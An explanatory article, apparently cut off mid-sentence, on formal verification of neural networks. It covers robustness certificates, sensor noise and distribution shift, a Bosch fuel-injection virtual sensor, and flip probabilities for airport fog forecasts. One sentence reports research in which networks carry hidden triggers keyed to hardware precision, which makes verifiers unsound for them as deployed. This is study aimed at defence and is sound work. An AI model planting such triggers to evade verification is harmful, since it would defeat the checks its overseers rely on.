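# Verified neural networks and real-world input variation: what robustness proofs say about measurement noise and distribution shift

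## What a proof about a neural network says, and how inputs vary in use

A neural network is a mathematical function whose parameters are fitted to examples during training. It takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, which the user reads as a class ("fog", "no fog") or a predicted quantity. Neural network verification means proving that these outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a stated set. Testing cannot establish this, because even a narrow range of a few sensor readings contains far more combinations than anyone could run.

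Interest in such proofs grew from the discovery that very small changes to an input can change a network's output in unexpected ways. Much of the research assumes an adversary who picks the most damaging small change. But inputs also vary without an adversary. Thermometers have limited precision, lenses get dirty, and a network trained on summer images has to work in winter. Whether a proof covers this variation depends on the set of inputs in the proof and on the sensor's actual errors.

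### Local robustness and distance

Most networks in this field consist of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the preceding layer, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, z), so positive values stay the same and negative values become zero. In a classifier, the last layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

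Write class(x) for the class that the network assigns to input x. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

for every x′ with distance(x′, x) ≤ ε: class(x′) = class(x).

The altered inputs x′ form the perturbation set. When the set consists of all inputs within a fixed distance of x, it is called a verified ball, and the statement proved for x is called a certificate. A certificate is local, so proving one for an image gives no information about the next image. Researchers therefore repeat the proof for hundreds or thousands of test inputs and report the share that succeeds. For a network that predicts a number, the corresponding proof shows that the output stays within stated bounds over the whole set. The aim is to bound the worst-case error, which is the largest error that any input in the set can cause, however unlikely that input is.

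Two distances are commonly used to measure how far an altered input is from the original. Suppose a weather network takes temperature, humidity and wind speed, each rescaled to comparable units, and the readings change by 1, 2 and 2 units. The largest-change distance is the biggest change in any one feature, which is 2. The Euclidean distance is the square root of 1 + 4 + 4, which is 3. If the verified ball has a radius of 2.5, it contains the altered input under the largest-change distance but not under the Euclidean distance.

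Under the largest-change distance, the ball is a box in which every feature may move by up to ε at the same time. The Euclidean distance from the centre of the box to its corners is 1.7ε with three features and 28ε for a small image of 784 pixels. A radius therefore means little without knowing which distance it refers to and how the developers scaled the features. A box can also have a different width for each feature, which is closer to how instrument makers state their tolerances.

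### How a verifier finds a proof

A network small enough to check by hand shows why some methods are fast and others exact. It has two inputs and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

The prediction is class A when y is positive and class B otherwise. At the input (2, 1) the units return 3 and 1, so y is 2 and the class is A.

In a box of radius 0.25 around that input, x₁ runs from 1.75 to 2.25 and x₂ from 0.75 to 1.25. Interval bound propagation carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLU units leave them unchanged. The lower bound on y from these intervals is the smallest h₁ minus the largest h₂, or 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. Since this bound is above zero, a few additions and subtractions are enough to prove that no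 input in the box gets class B.

At radius 0.75, the same arithmetic gives h₁ ≥ 1.5 and h₂ ≤ 2.5, so the lower bound on y is −1 and the method returns "unknown". But no input in the box produces a y near −1. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the two units. It combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, though the first requires a small x₁ and the second a large one.

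An exact method recovers it by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit is on, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.5 everywhere in the box. If x₁ < x₂, the second unit returns zero, and y = x₁ + x₂, which is more than 2.5. The class is A in both cases. The first unit needs no split because its sum never falls below 1.5.

Verification is hard because each ReLU unit can be on or off, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case. Satisfiability solvers search for a counterexample, an assignment of values to all units that obeys the network's equations, keeps the input in the box and changes the class. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds. Mixed-integer programming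 instead gives each unit a variable that is 0 for off or 1 for on, and minimizes y. In principle, both approaches settle every question, given enough time.

Another improvement on intervals, which takes less computation, is to propagate straight lines. Where a ReLU unit bends within its input range, the verifier replaces it with a line that lies above it. In the example at radius 0.75, x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.5 to 2.5, and the line through the two end points gives h₂ ≤ (5/6)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5). Substituting this into the formula for y gives y ≥ (1/6)x₁ + (11/6)x₂ − 5/12, and the minimum of this lower bound over the box is 0.25. This is below the true minimum of 0.5, but it is positive and required no case split.

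| Radius | Lower bound on y from intervals | Lower bound on y from lines | True minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | −3 | −1.25 | −0.5 |

At radius 1.25 the property is false, because the input (2, −0.25) gives y = −0.5. The two bounding methods cannot distinguish a false property from a true one that they fail to prove, so verifiers also run a separate search for counterexamples.

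Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval and line bounds are sound but incomplete. Branch-and-bound makes them complete by splitting a hard problem into smaller ones, by input range or by the state of a unit, until these bounds suffice for each one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier of recent years, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, runs branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. Randomized smoothing takes the majority class over many noisy copies of an input and obtains certificates statistically.

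### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks of 300 ReLU units each, an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turning instructions to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading and the two speeds. They proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course. The input sets in these proofs are ranges of feet, angles and feet per second, which an engineer can compare directly with flight conditions, unlike a ball around a test image.

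Even so, a property of this kind covers only a single run of the network (it is "open-loop"), so proving it does not prove that the aircraft is safe. In flight, each advisory turns the aircraft and so changes the input the network receives a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensor information, advisories that take effect at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from collision states, with less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and no vertical separation, and worked backward in one-second steps to see whether any path led there from outside the system's operating range of 60,760 feet. To keep the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. Where the rounded system failed, they refined the grid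 until they found collisions in the original system as well.

So the prototype could fail even without measurement error. Bak and Tran obtained a guarantee for the rounded system, but only under stricter limits on the aircraft's own speed. Researchers now run separate competitions for open-loop properties and for the behaviour of whole systems that contain a network (Sasaki, 2026).

The open-loop competition, VNN-COMP, best shows what verifiers can do. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN again came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code,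 came second. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. In early work, the same problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

Image classifiers remain harder to verify. The best tool settled 38 of 60 instances that Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition report's two lead authors, had chosen partly for their difficulty. In two of the networks used for those instances, a larger radius came with lower accuracy. One correctly classifies 83.54% of test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. For 66.04% of the test images, it is both correct and proven to keep the same class when each pixel changes by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. The other network has the same architecture but was trained to withstand changes of 8 steps. It classifies 57.19% correctly and has proofs for 35.49%. A developer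 who wants a larger radius to cover more sensor noise may therefore have to accept a less accurate classifier.

A certificate also applies to only one set of parameters. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on handwritten digits that differed only in the random seed, and stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy. At one radius, the share of test images with a certificate averaged 54.3% across the networks, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Ten seeds and one architecture are a small sample, and the spread was narrower on a second dataset, of Mars images. Still, a team that retrains its network has to redo the proofs, and equal accuracy does not indicate that the results will be the same.

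The network in the proof also differs from the one in the device. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its results to a limited number of digits. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs that a formally verified certifier had accepted as robust, even though the network, when run with rounding, gave a different class to another input within the certified radius. These radii were too small to matter for the task in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but some were large enough to matter in 16-bit formats. Murray offers a certifier that accounts for the rounding. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden triggers that respond to the precision of the hardware or the order in which it adds numbers, and none of the verifiers they tested was sound for all of these networks as deployed. Someone has to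 plant such a trigger, but rounding also causes verifiers to make mistakes without one. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark aimed at rounding, on which 3% of the verifiers' verdicts were wrong. For an untampered network running at 32 bits, measurement error is usually a far larger concern than rounding.

### How inputs vary in use

Random measurement error scatters readings around the true value and is usually summarized by a standard deviation, σ. If the error follows the normal distribution, a box that allows 2σ either way contains it about 95% of the time. With three independent sensors of this kind, all three errors fall inside the box about 87% of the time. Coverage is the probability that real input error falls inside the perturbation set. Because the normal distribution is unbounded, no finite box has 100% coverage.

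Bias is an error that stays the same, or changes slowly, across readings. Slowly changing bias is called drift, and can occur as a sensor ages between calibrations. A bias of one σ lowers the coverage of the 2σ box for a single sensor from 95% to 84%. Averaging many readings reduces random error but leaves bias unchanged. Bias also makes mistakes recur, because it shifts every input near the same class boundary in the same direction. A statement of measurement uncertainty should cover both random error and bias, and laboratories draw up an uncertainty budget to account for them.

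A faulty sensor, such as one that is stuck, disconnected or iced over, returns a number with little or no relation to the true value, possibly from anywhere in its range. A ball sized for normal noise will not contain such a reading. One could verify the network over a long, thin box in which the suspect feature takes any value while the others stay close to their readings. This would show whether the prediction stays the same if that sensor is lost. A network that relies heavily on one input will often, and perhaps rightly, fail this test.

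Inputs also vary through distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. This can happen even when the sensor works perfectly. A camera in fog records the fog correctly, so the foggy image is not a clean image plus measurement error. Shift also tends to change many features at once and by large amounts, as when dusk darkens every pixel. Engineers try to contain the problem by stating an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, but a verifier cannot take a list of conditions as input unless they are translated into a set of pixel values.

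A certificate covers a real source of variation only if its perturbation set contains that variation, which depends on both the size and the centre of the set. In operation the system has the reading and not the true value. If the reading is off by no more than ε, the true value lies within ε of the reading, so a certificate of radius ε computed at the reading covers it. Many certificates, however, are computed at test inputs before deployment, and a new reading will rarely fall inside one of their perturbation sets. The share of test inputs with a certificate can still serve as a statistical estimate of the share among new inputs, but this estimate holds only as long as the new data resemble the test data, so it can't be relied on under distribution shift.

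A proof does not show how likely variation outside the set is. If the certificate holds for the set, the flip probability, meaning the probability that random input error changes the prediction, is at most one minus the coverage. The true probability may be far lower, since most errors outside the set can be harmless. A single input in a far corner of the box can also make the proof fail, even if real noise would almost never produce that input. A worst-case method is therefore both too narrow and too strict for random error, and how much each problem matters depends on the number of features and the shape of the noise.

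Local robustness means that the predicted class stays constant, not that it is correct. A collision-avoidance network that answered "clear of conflict" to every input would be robust at any radius around every input. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, lists three sources of error in the learning itself: the chosen family of functions may not contain a good enough one, the training data are only a sample, and the optimization may stop short of the best fit. Input and rounding errors add to these. The probability of a wrong answer is at most the probability that the network is wrong on the true input plus the probability that input error flips the prediction. A certificate, together with knowledge of the sensor, can limit the flip probability. Estimating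 how often the network is wrong on true inputs requires correctly labelled data from the conditions of use.

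## Fuel injection: proving an error bound for measured sensor noise

The most direct way to include measured noise in a proof is to give each sensor its own width in the box. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) does this for a vehicle engine. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering company Bosch, built a virtual sensor, a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from the readings of existing sensors. Theirs estimates the amount of fuel injected into the engine during a short interval. Better estimates improve fuel efficiency and safety.

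The proof bounds how far the estimate can be from the true amount, much like the accuracy stated on a physical sensor's data sheet.

### The network and its noise box

The network takes a time series of readings from one sensor and one reading from a second sensor, whose value is essentially constant during the interval. Wong and colleagues scaled all inputs and the output to between 0 and 1. They trained the network on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000. It has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, because a much larger network would not suit the engine controller.

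Based on the noise they observed in the measurements, Wong and colleagues let each reading in the time series change by up to 1% and the second sensor's reading by up to 0.1%, keeping all values between 0 and 1. A single radius of 1% for both sensors would have covered errors in the second sensor ten times larger than the assumed noise, which could have loosened the bound but not tightened it. They do not say whether 1% is the largest error they saw or a standard deviation. The bound covers much more of the real noise if 1% is the largest error.

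### From output bounds to an error bound

Suppose a verifier has shown that the output f(z) stays between ℓ and u for every input z in the box, and the true amount is y. The squared error grows as the output moves away from y in either direction, so its largest value over the interval is at one of the two ends:

(f(z) − y)² ≤ max((ℓ − y)², (u − y)²) for every z in the box.

If y is 0.50 and the output stays between 0.46 and 0.57, the squared error is at most 0.07², or 0.0049. The relative error is at most 0.07/0.50, or 14%.

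Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error at the recorded inputs. Robust training adjusts them to reduce the right-hand side of the inequality instead. Because ℓ and u come from a formula in the weights, the training software can calculate how a small change in each weight would move them. Each step tends to narrow the interval between ℓ and u or bring it closer to y. To get the formula, Wong and colleagues replaced each ReLU unit with straight-line limits, which turns the search for the worst input into a linear program. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives a valid bound. The software can therefore calculate a bound quickly without fully solving the linear program.

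This "dual bound" can be too loose, so they also verified the finished networks exactly with mixed-integer programming. The 32 units have about 4.3 billion on-off combinations, but in a small box many units never switch, and the solver can discard whole groups of the remaining cases at once. Checking all 1,000 test inputs for one network took 15 to 20 minutes, or about a second per input. Exact verification was practical because the network was small, as the engine controller's limited hardware required.

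### Four networks compared

Wong and colleagues trained the same architecture in four ways. The first network had standard training, and the second had training examples with random noise drawn from the box. The third had robust training. For the fourth they "targeted" the upper part of the output range, from 0.6 to 1.0, where accuracy typically matters more. Its training minimized

0.8 × (squared error on all examples) + 0.2 × (bound on squared error for the upper range).

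They measured the mean relative error over the test inputs under four conditions: the inputs as recorded, uniform random noise (averaged over 1,000 draws), an attack that searches for damaging noise in ten small steps, and the exact worst case.

| Training | Recorded inputs | Random noise | Attack | Exact worst case | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
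| With noisy data | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Targeted | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Random noise raises the standard network's error by about 2 percentage points, and the worst noise from the same box raises it by 39. Robust training nearly removes the effect of random noise and cuts the worst case by almost two thirds, but it raises the error on the recorded inputs by about 4 points. Robust training also makes the network easier to verify, with a dual bound 0.33 points above the exact result, compared with 4.46 for the standard network, probably because training minimized that bound.

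The 16.51% guarantee is an average over 1,000 test inputs, each with its own worst-case noise, so it does not limit the error of any single estimate. For the smallest fifth of injection amounts, the average worst-case error is 34.52%, and some inputs must be worse. The largest worst-case error from the same calculation would limit the error of every estimate, but only around the inputs tested. The proof also treats the recorded readings as the true signal, so if they already contained sensor noise, the box adds more.

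### Which network to install

Under random noise the standard network is more accurate on average than the robust one, 8.76% against 10.89%. The robust network has by far the better guarantee. To see how often bad noise would have to occur for the robust network to be the better choice, suppose that a fraction p of inputs carry the worst noise in the box and the rest carry uniform noise. The two networks have the same mean error when

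8.76(1 − p) + 45.63p = 10.89(1 − p) + 16.51p,

which gives p ≈ 0.07. Against the network trained with noisy data, which is the best of the four under random noise, the figure rises to 14%. If the noise really is independent from reading to reading, near-worst patterns will be much rarer than this, and the robust network is a poor choice by mean error. It becomes attractive if one gross error does more harm than many small ones, or if something in the sensor produces bad patterns repeatedly.

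The choice also depends on how much fuel the engine injects:

| Training | Smallest fifth: random noise | Smallest fifth: worst case | Largest fifth: random noise | Largest fifth: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.89% | 125.43% | 3.13% | 15.14% |
| With noisy data | 18.89% | 91.05% | 2.97% | 12.90% |
| Robust | 20.17% | 34.52% | 6.79% | 9.05% |
| Targeted | 20.68% | 107.48% | 3.03% | 9.03% |

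For the largest fifth of amounts, the targeted network matches the robust network's guarantee and has slightly lower error than the standard one under random noise. Over the whole upper range, from 0.6 to 1.0, its worst-case error is at most 10.69%, compared with 17.78% for standard training, and its error on the recorded inputs is about 3%, compared with 2.7%. The trade-off is a very weak guarantee for small amounts. If the specification only covers the upper range, the targeted network is clearly the best choice.

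Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify also generally perform far worse on clean data than conventional ones, according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They object to judging a training method by a single setting, because each method's settings trade accuracy against provable robustness. When they tuned several methods across the whole trade-off, they often found better settings than the published ones, and the progress of recent years looked smaller than earlier papers had suggested. Wong and colleagues report only one weighting, 0.8 to 0.2, for their targeted network. Other weightings, or the same mixture applied to the whole output range, might give a much better guarantee than the standard network's while giving up less than 4 points.

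### Random noise, bias and the worst case

Over a small box, a network's output changes almost linearly with its inputs. Suppose the estimate responds to two successive readings as 3x₁ − 2x₂, and each reading has an error of up to Δ. The worst case is an error of +Δ in the first and −Δ in the second, which shifts the estimate by 5Δ. A bias of Δ in both readings shifts it by only 3Δ − 2Δ = Δ. Independent uniform errors shift it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2.1Δ.

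If the response is 3x₁ + 2x₂ instead, the worst case is still 5Δ and the standard deviation is still 2.1Δ, but the bias now shifts the output by the full 5Δ. So a network that mainly uses differences between readings tolerates bias well, while one that adds readings together can reach its worst-case error whenever the sensor is miscalibrated.

This suggests that independent noise favours the standard fuel network, and favours the one trained with noisy data even more. A bias or slow drift across the whole time series could favour the robust network, if the standard network responds to most readings in the same direction. Wong and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to test by shifting every reading in a series by the same amount, from −1% to +1%, and recording each network's error.

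*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark without proofs, offers some evidence on biased and drifting sensors. It simulated ten kinds of sensor failure on nine datasets, including battery charge, heart rate and tyre temperature. It corrupted one sensor at a time, by up to three standard deviations of that sensor's normal signal, so most of the simulated errors were far larger than those in the fuel study. Every model had at least one setting in which it did worse than always guessing the average. An ensemble of decision trees with no special training did best under random noise and outliers. Networks with special training did best under the other eight failures. One pretrained on simulated faults did best under bias, drift and stuck sensors, and one trained on adversarial attacks did best under scaling errors.

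Attack training lowered the ratio of error under failure to error on clean data from 1.72 to 1.25. But the averages that Brandt and colleagues report imply that most of this improvement came from higher clean error, which rose by about a third, while error under failure fell by only about 3%. In the fuel study, by contrast, the worst-case error itself fell.

### "Any sensor noise"

Wong and colleagues prove that the mean relative error is at most 16.5% for any noise that changes the first sensor's readings by up to 1% and the second's by up to 0.1%. Their abstract states this guarantee too broadly, as holding "under any sensor noise".

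Gaussian (normally distributed) noise has no such limits. A series of ten independent readings stays inside the box only about 2% of the time if 1% is one standard deviation, and about 97% of the time if it is three. Wong and colleagues do not give the number of readings, and a longer series would leave the box more often in both cases. For noise without a limit, guarantees have to be probabilistic. For the related problem of estimating a dynamical system's parameters from noisy data, *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) derives a set that contains the true parameters with high probability.

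For constant bias, by contrast, the bound can be valid but much too pessimistic. The guarantee covers a bias of up to 1% in the first sensor, because the biased readings stay inside the box. But a constant bias moves all the readings together, so the biased series lie on a line through the box. The worst input may be far from that line, for instance in a corner where neighbouring readings jump in opposite directions.

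A perturbation set that separates the two kinds of error would be tighter. Suppose all readings share an offset of up to 0.8% and each also has its own error of up to 0.2%. The total is never more than 1%, so the original box contains this set. For the response 3x₁ − 2x₂, the box allows a shift of 5%, while the smaller set allows 0.8% from the offset and 5 × 0.2% = 1% from the separate errors, or 1.8% in total. Existing verifiers could handle this set, because adding a shared offset is a linear step that can go before the network's first layer. However, the engineer would need to know how much of the measured noise is bias, which a single figure such as "1%" does not show.

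A stuck or disconnected sensor can give readings far outside either set, and a larger box is probably the wrong remedy. Brandt and colleagues examined the case where a reliable fault detector replaces the failed sensor's signal with its average. In that case, a network trained with randomly missing sensors had an error only about 3% above its clean error.

### Why use a worst-case bound at all

Wong and colleagues concede that their virtual sensor may never be exposed to worst-case noise in use. The main argument for a worst-case bound is that engineers often know the limits of an error without knowing its distribution. Kreinovich explains in *Interval Computations and Interval-Related Statistical Techniques* that manufacturers usually state an upper bound on a sensor's error. Learning the distribution requires comparing the sensor with a much more accurate instrument. On the factory floor,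 this comparison often costs ten times as much as the sensor, so manufacturers rarely do it.

The common simplifying assumption that errors are independent and uniform within their limits can greatly understate the total error. Kreinovich shows this for a sum of n readings, each with an error of up to Δ. The total error can reach nΔ, but its standard deviation under that assumption is only Δ√(n/3). For 100 readings, the largest possible error is 100Δ, while three standard deviations come to about 17Δ. If all the errors had the same cause and the same sign, the total could be almost six times the three-standard-deviation figure.

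The fuel sensor is exposed to this risk because all readings in the time series come from one device, so a calibration error or a change in temperature could shift them together. The 8.76% for the standard network is based on independent noise and may be too optimistic. The worst-case figure of 45.63% is based on a pattern of errors that the sensor may never produce, but it holds however the errors are correlated.

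The error bound still depends on the sensor noise limits being right. In *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements*, Calafiore (2026) argues that a fixed limit is more credible than an assumed Gaussian distribution when equipment ages or conditions vary. He suggests taking the limits from calibration data, the manufacturer's specifications, or a Gaussian distribution cut off at three standard deviations. The last option brings back the assumption that the method was meant to avoid. Limits can also become outdated, because the drift that makes a distribution unreliable can also push a sensor's error beyond its stated accuracy.

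*Probabilistic Optimal Estimation and Filtering under Uncertainty* (2012) describes methods that compromise between the two approaches by treating noise as random but confined to a bounded set. The random-noise results in the fuel study treat noise the same way. For a real installation, it would make sense to report both figures, using random noise with the correlations measured in the sensor.

### Error bounds in later work

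Since 2020, researchers have verified few networks of this type but many image classifiers. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) studied another time-series network, which estimates the charge of a battery from five inputs, including voltage, current and temperature. For each of 100 time steps, they tried to prove that the estimate stays within 5% of the actual charge. With 1% noise on all inputs, they succeeded at every step, but with 2.5% they succeeded at none. When only one input was noisy, they succeeded at every step even with 10% noise. The number of sensors that err at the same time can therefore matter more than the size of each error. Their method is incomplete, so the failures at 2.5% do not show that the estimate can actually leave the 5% range.

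They centred that range on the actual value, so a proof covers accuracy as well as stability, and an inaccurate network fails whatever the noise. A second network, which estimates the remaining life of a turbine engine, had proofs for at most 13% of steps. Pal and colleagues note that its estimates did not follow the actual remaining life well.

Randomized smoothing also works for numerical outputs. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, average a network's output over many noisy copies of the input and ask how far the input can move before this average changes by more than ε. Their simplest answer is a Euclidean radius of

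R = σ√ln(1 + ε²/C),

where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and C is the variance of the network's output under that noise. If the permitted change equals the standard deviation of the output, the radius is 0.83σ. They obtain larger radii by also measuring how steeply the average changes. Their test task was to estimate the rotation of handwritten digits. For a biased sensor, a Euclidean radius is an awkward fit, because an offset b in n readings has length b√n. With 100 readings, a radius R covers a shared offset of only R/10.

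Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, give conditions under which a control loop containing a neural-network virtual sensor is stable. Stability is a separate matter from the size of the sensor's estimation error under noise.

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the fuel study. An observer estimates the hidden state of a moving system from its measured output over time. The researchers knew the equations of their test systems, so they could use α,β-CROWN to bound the distance between the estimated and true states across a whole region, whereas the fuel study had to rely on 1,000 recorded inputs. The bound applies in the long run, after the observer has settled.

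For one oscillator, whose two variables stay within about ±2.1 and ±2.7, the error bound is 0.112 with perfect measurements. With simulated noise at 1% of the peak output, it rises about sixfold, to 0.685. Berin-Costain and colleagues set the noise limit in this proof at 0.033, the largest noise value in their simulation. The guarantee therefore holds only while later noise stays below that value, and someone would have to establish the limit for a real sensor by calibration.

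## Fog forecasts at Graz airport: the probability that input error changes a prediction

Some datasets include estimates of their own error. The weather archive ERA5, for example, contains ten slightly different versions of past weather, and the spread between them indicates how uncertain each value is. *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) uses such estimates to calculate how likely input error is to change a single prediction. A 2023 revision adds a network that predicts poor visibility at the airport in Graz, Austria.

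Scher and Trügler argue that a common robustness score, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction, does not measure robustness to errors that happen by chance, such as noise, measurement error and data-processing mistakes. A complete verifier can find this distance, because certificates exist up to it and no further. If they are right, a prediction with a larger certified radius is not necessarily safer from sensor noise.

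### Defining the flip probability

Let x be an input and e an error added to it. The function L(x, e) is 1 if the error changes the predicted class and 0 if it does not. The density pₓ(e) describes how likely each error is at x. The flip probability is then

P(x) = ∫ L(x, e) pₓ(e) de,

where the integral runs over all possible errors. It adds up the probability of every error that changes the class. Scher and Trügler define robustness as 1 − P(x).

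The density has the subscript x because the distribution of errors can depend on the input. A thermometer may be noisier at high temperatures than at low ones, and a reading in percent must stay between 0 and 100.

The formula in the revised paper also divides this integral by ∫ L(x, e) de, the volume of the region where the class changes. This appears to be a mistake, because the density already integrates to one and the division would turn a probability into an average density. If the region is infinite, as it is on the far side of a straight boundary, the result would be zero. Scher and Trügler's worked solutions in the appendix omit the division.

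*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes this probability to Webb and colleagues, who had already used it in 2018 to assess how often random perturbations succeed as an attack. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) compared the overall robustness of image classifiers under everyday disturbances. Scher and Trügler instead assess each prediction separately, using an error distribution taken from the application.

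### Same distance, different probability

Suppose a classifier returns "yes" only if both of its inputs exceed 0, and each input has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. At a "yes" input (a, b), the prediction stays the same if both values remain positive after the errors are added. The probability of this is Φ(a) × Φ(b), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

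The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 5) are both at distance 1 from the boundary, but their flip probabilities differ. At (1, 1), both values stay above zero with probability 0.841 × 0.841 = 0.71, so the flip probability is 0.29. At (1, 5), the second value almost never falls below zero, so the flip probability is 1 − 0.841 = 0.16.

| Input | Prediction | Distance to nearest changed prediction | Flip probability |
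|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | yes | 1 | 0.16 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 0.29 |
| (1.2, 1.2) | yes | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | yes | 0.1 | 0.71 |
| (−1, −1) | no | 1.41 | 0.025 |

An input farther from the boundary can also be more likely to flip. For example, (1.2, 1.2) is farther away than (1, 5) but has a higher flip probability, because errors in either feature can change its class. On the other side of the corner, (−1, −1) flips only if both errors are large and positive, so its flip probability is 0.025, compared with 0.079 for an input at the same distance from a straight boundary.

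Both (1, 5) and (1, 1) have a certificate for a box that extends almost 1 in each direction. The errors stay inside this box about 47% of the time, so the certificate guarantees only that the flip probability is at most about 0.53. Because this bound is the same for both inputs, it does not help to rank them.

Even when the distance to the boundary and the size of each sensor's error stay the same, the flip probability depends on the direction of the error as well as the shape of the boundary. Suppose a second classifier returns "yes" if the sum of the inputs exceeds 0, and the input is (1, 1). The boundary is straight and 1.41 away. If the two errors are independent, the flip probability is 0.079. If they have a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because both sensors warm up together, the probability rises to 0.15. With a correlation of −0.9, the errors nearly cancel in the sum, and the probability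 drops to about 4 in a million.

For a straight boundary and normal errors, the distance can be corrected simply by dividing it by the standard deviation of the error perpendicular to the boundary. Scher and Trügler consider this correction but point out that it does not help where the boundary bends. They also reject using the error density at the nearest changed input. In the corner example, this density is the same for (1, 1) and (1, 5), although the prediction is almost twice as likely to change at one point as at the other.

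Distance remains useful when an engineer knows a limit on the error but not its distribution. The flip probability requires more information about the sensor, but is more useful if that information is right.

### Estimating it by sampling

Formulas for the flip probability exist only for simple classifiers. For all others, Scher and Trügler use Monte Carlo sampling:

1. Write a function that draws random errors from the distribution for the input in question.
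2. Draw a large number of errors and add each one to the input.
3. Run the classifier on the altered inputs and calculate the share with a different class from the original.

The method uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works for a neural network, a decision tree or a set of hand-written rules. With 10,000 draws, the estimate for the input (1, 1) above would be within about 0.01 of the true 0.29 in 95% of cases.

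The simplest way to model errors in continuous features is a normal distribution with a covariance matrix, which gives the variance of each feature's error and how the errors in each pair of features vary together. For a categorical feature, such as type of cloud, Scher and Trügler suggest a table of the probabilities of recording each category as each of the others. They describe the table as symmetric, but real mistakes need not be, since an observer might mistake mist for clear air more often than the reverse.

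If the model predicts a number, the user chooses a threshold and counts the output as changed when it moves by more than that amount. For the fuel sensor, this would give the probability that noise shifts an estimate by more than, say, 5%, which neither the average error nor the worst case provides.

### Flowers and radar signals

Scher and Trügler first compared the two measures on standard datasets with artificial errors. For the Iris data, which contain measurements of flowers, they kept two of the classes and trained a random forest, which combined the votes of ten decision trees. For the Ionosphere data, which describe radar signals with 32 continuous features, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units. They used normally distributed errors and varied the scale from about 0.001 to 100. For each test input, they computed the robustness from 10,000 samples and the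 distance with existing search methods.

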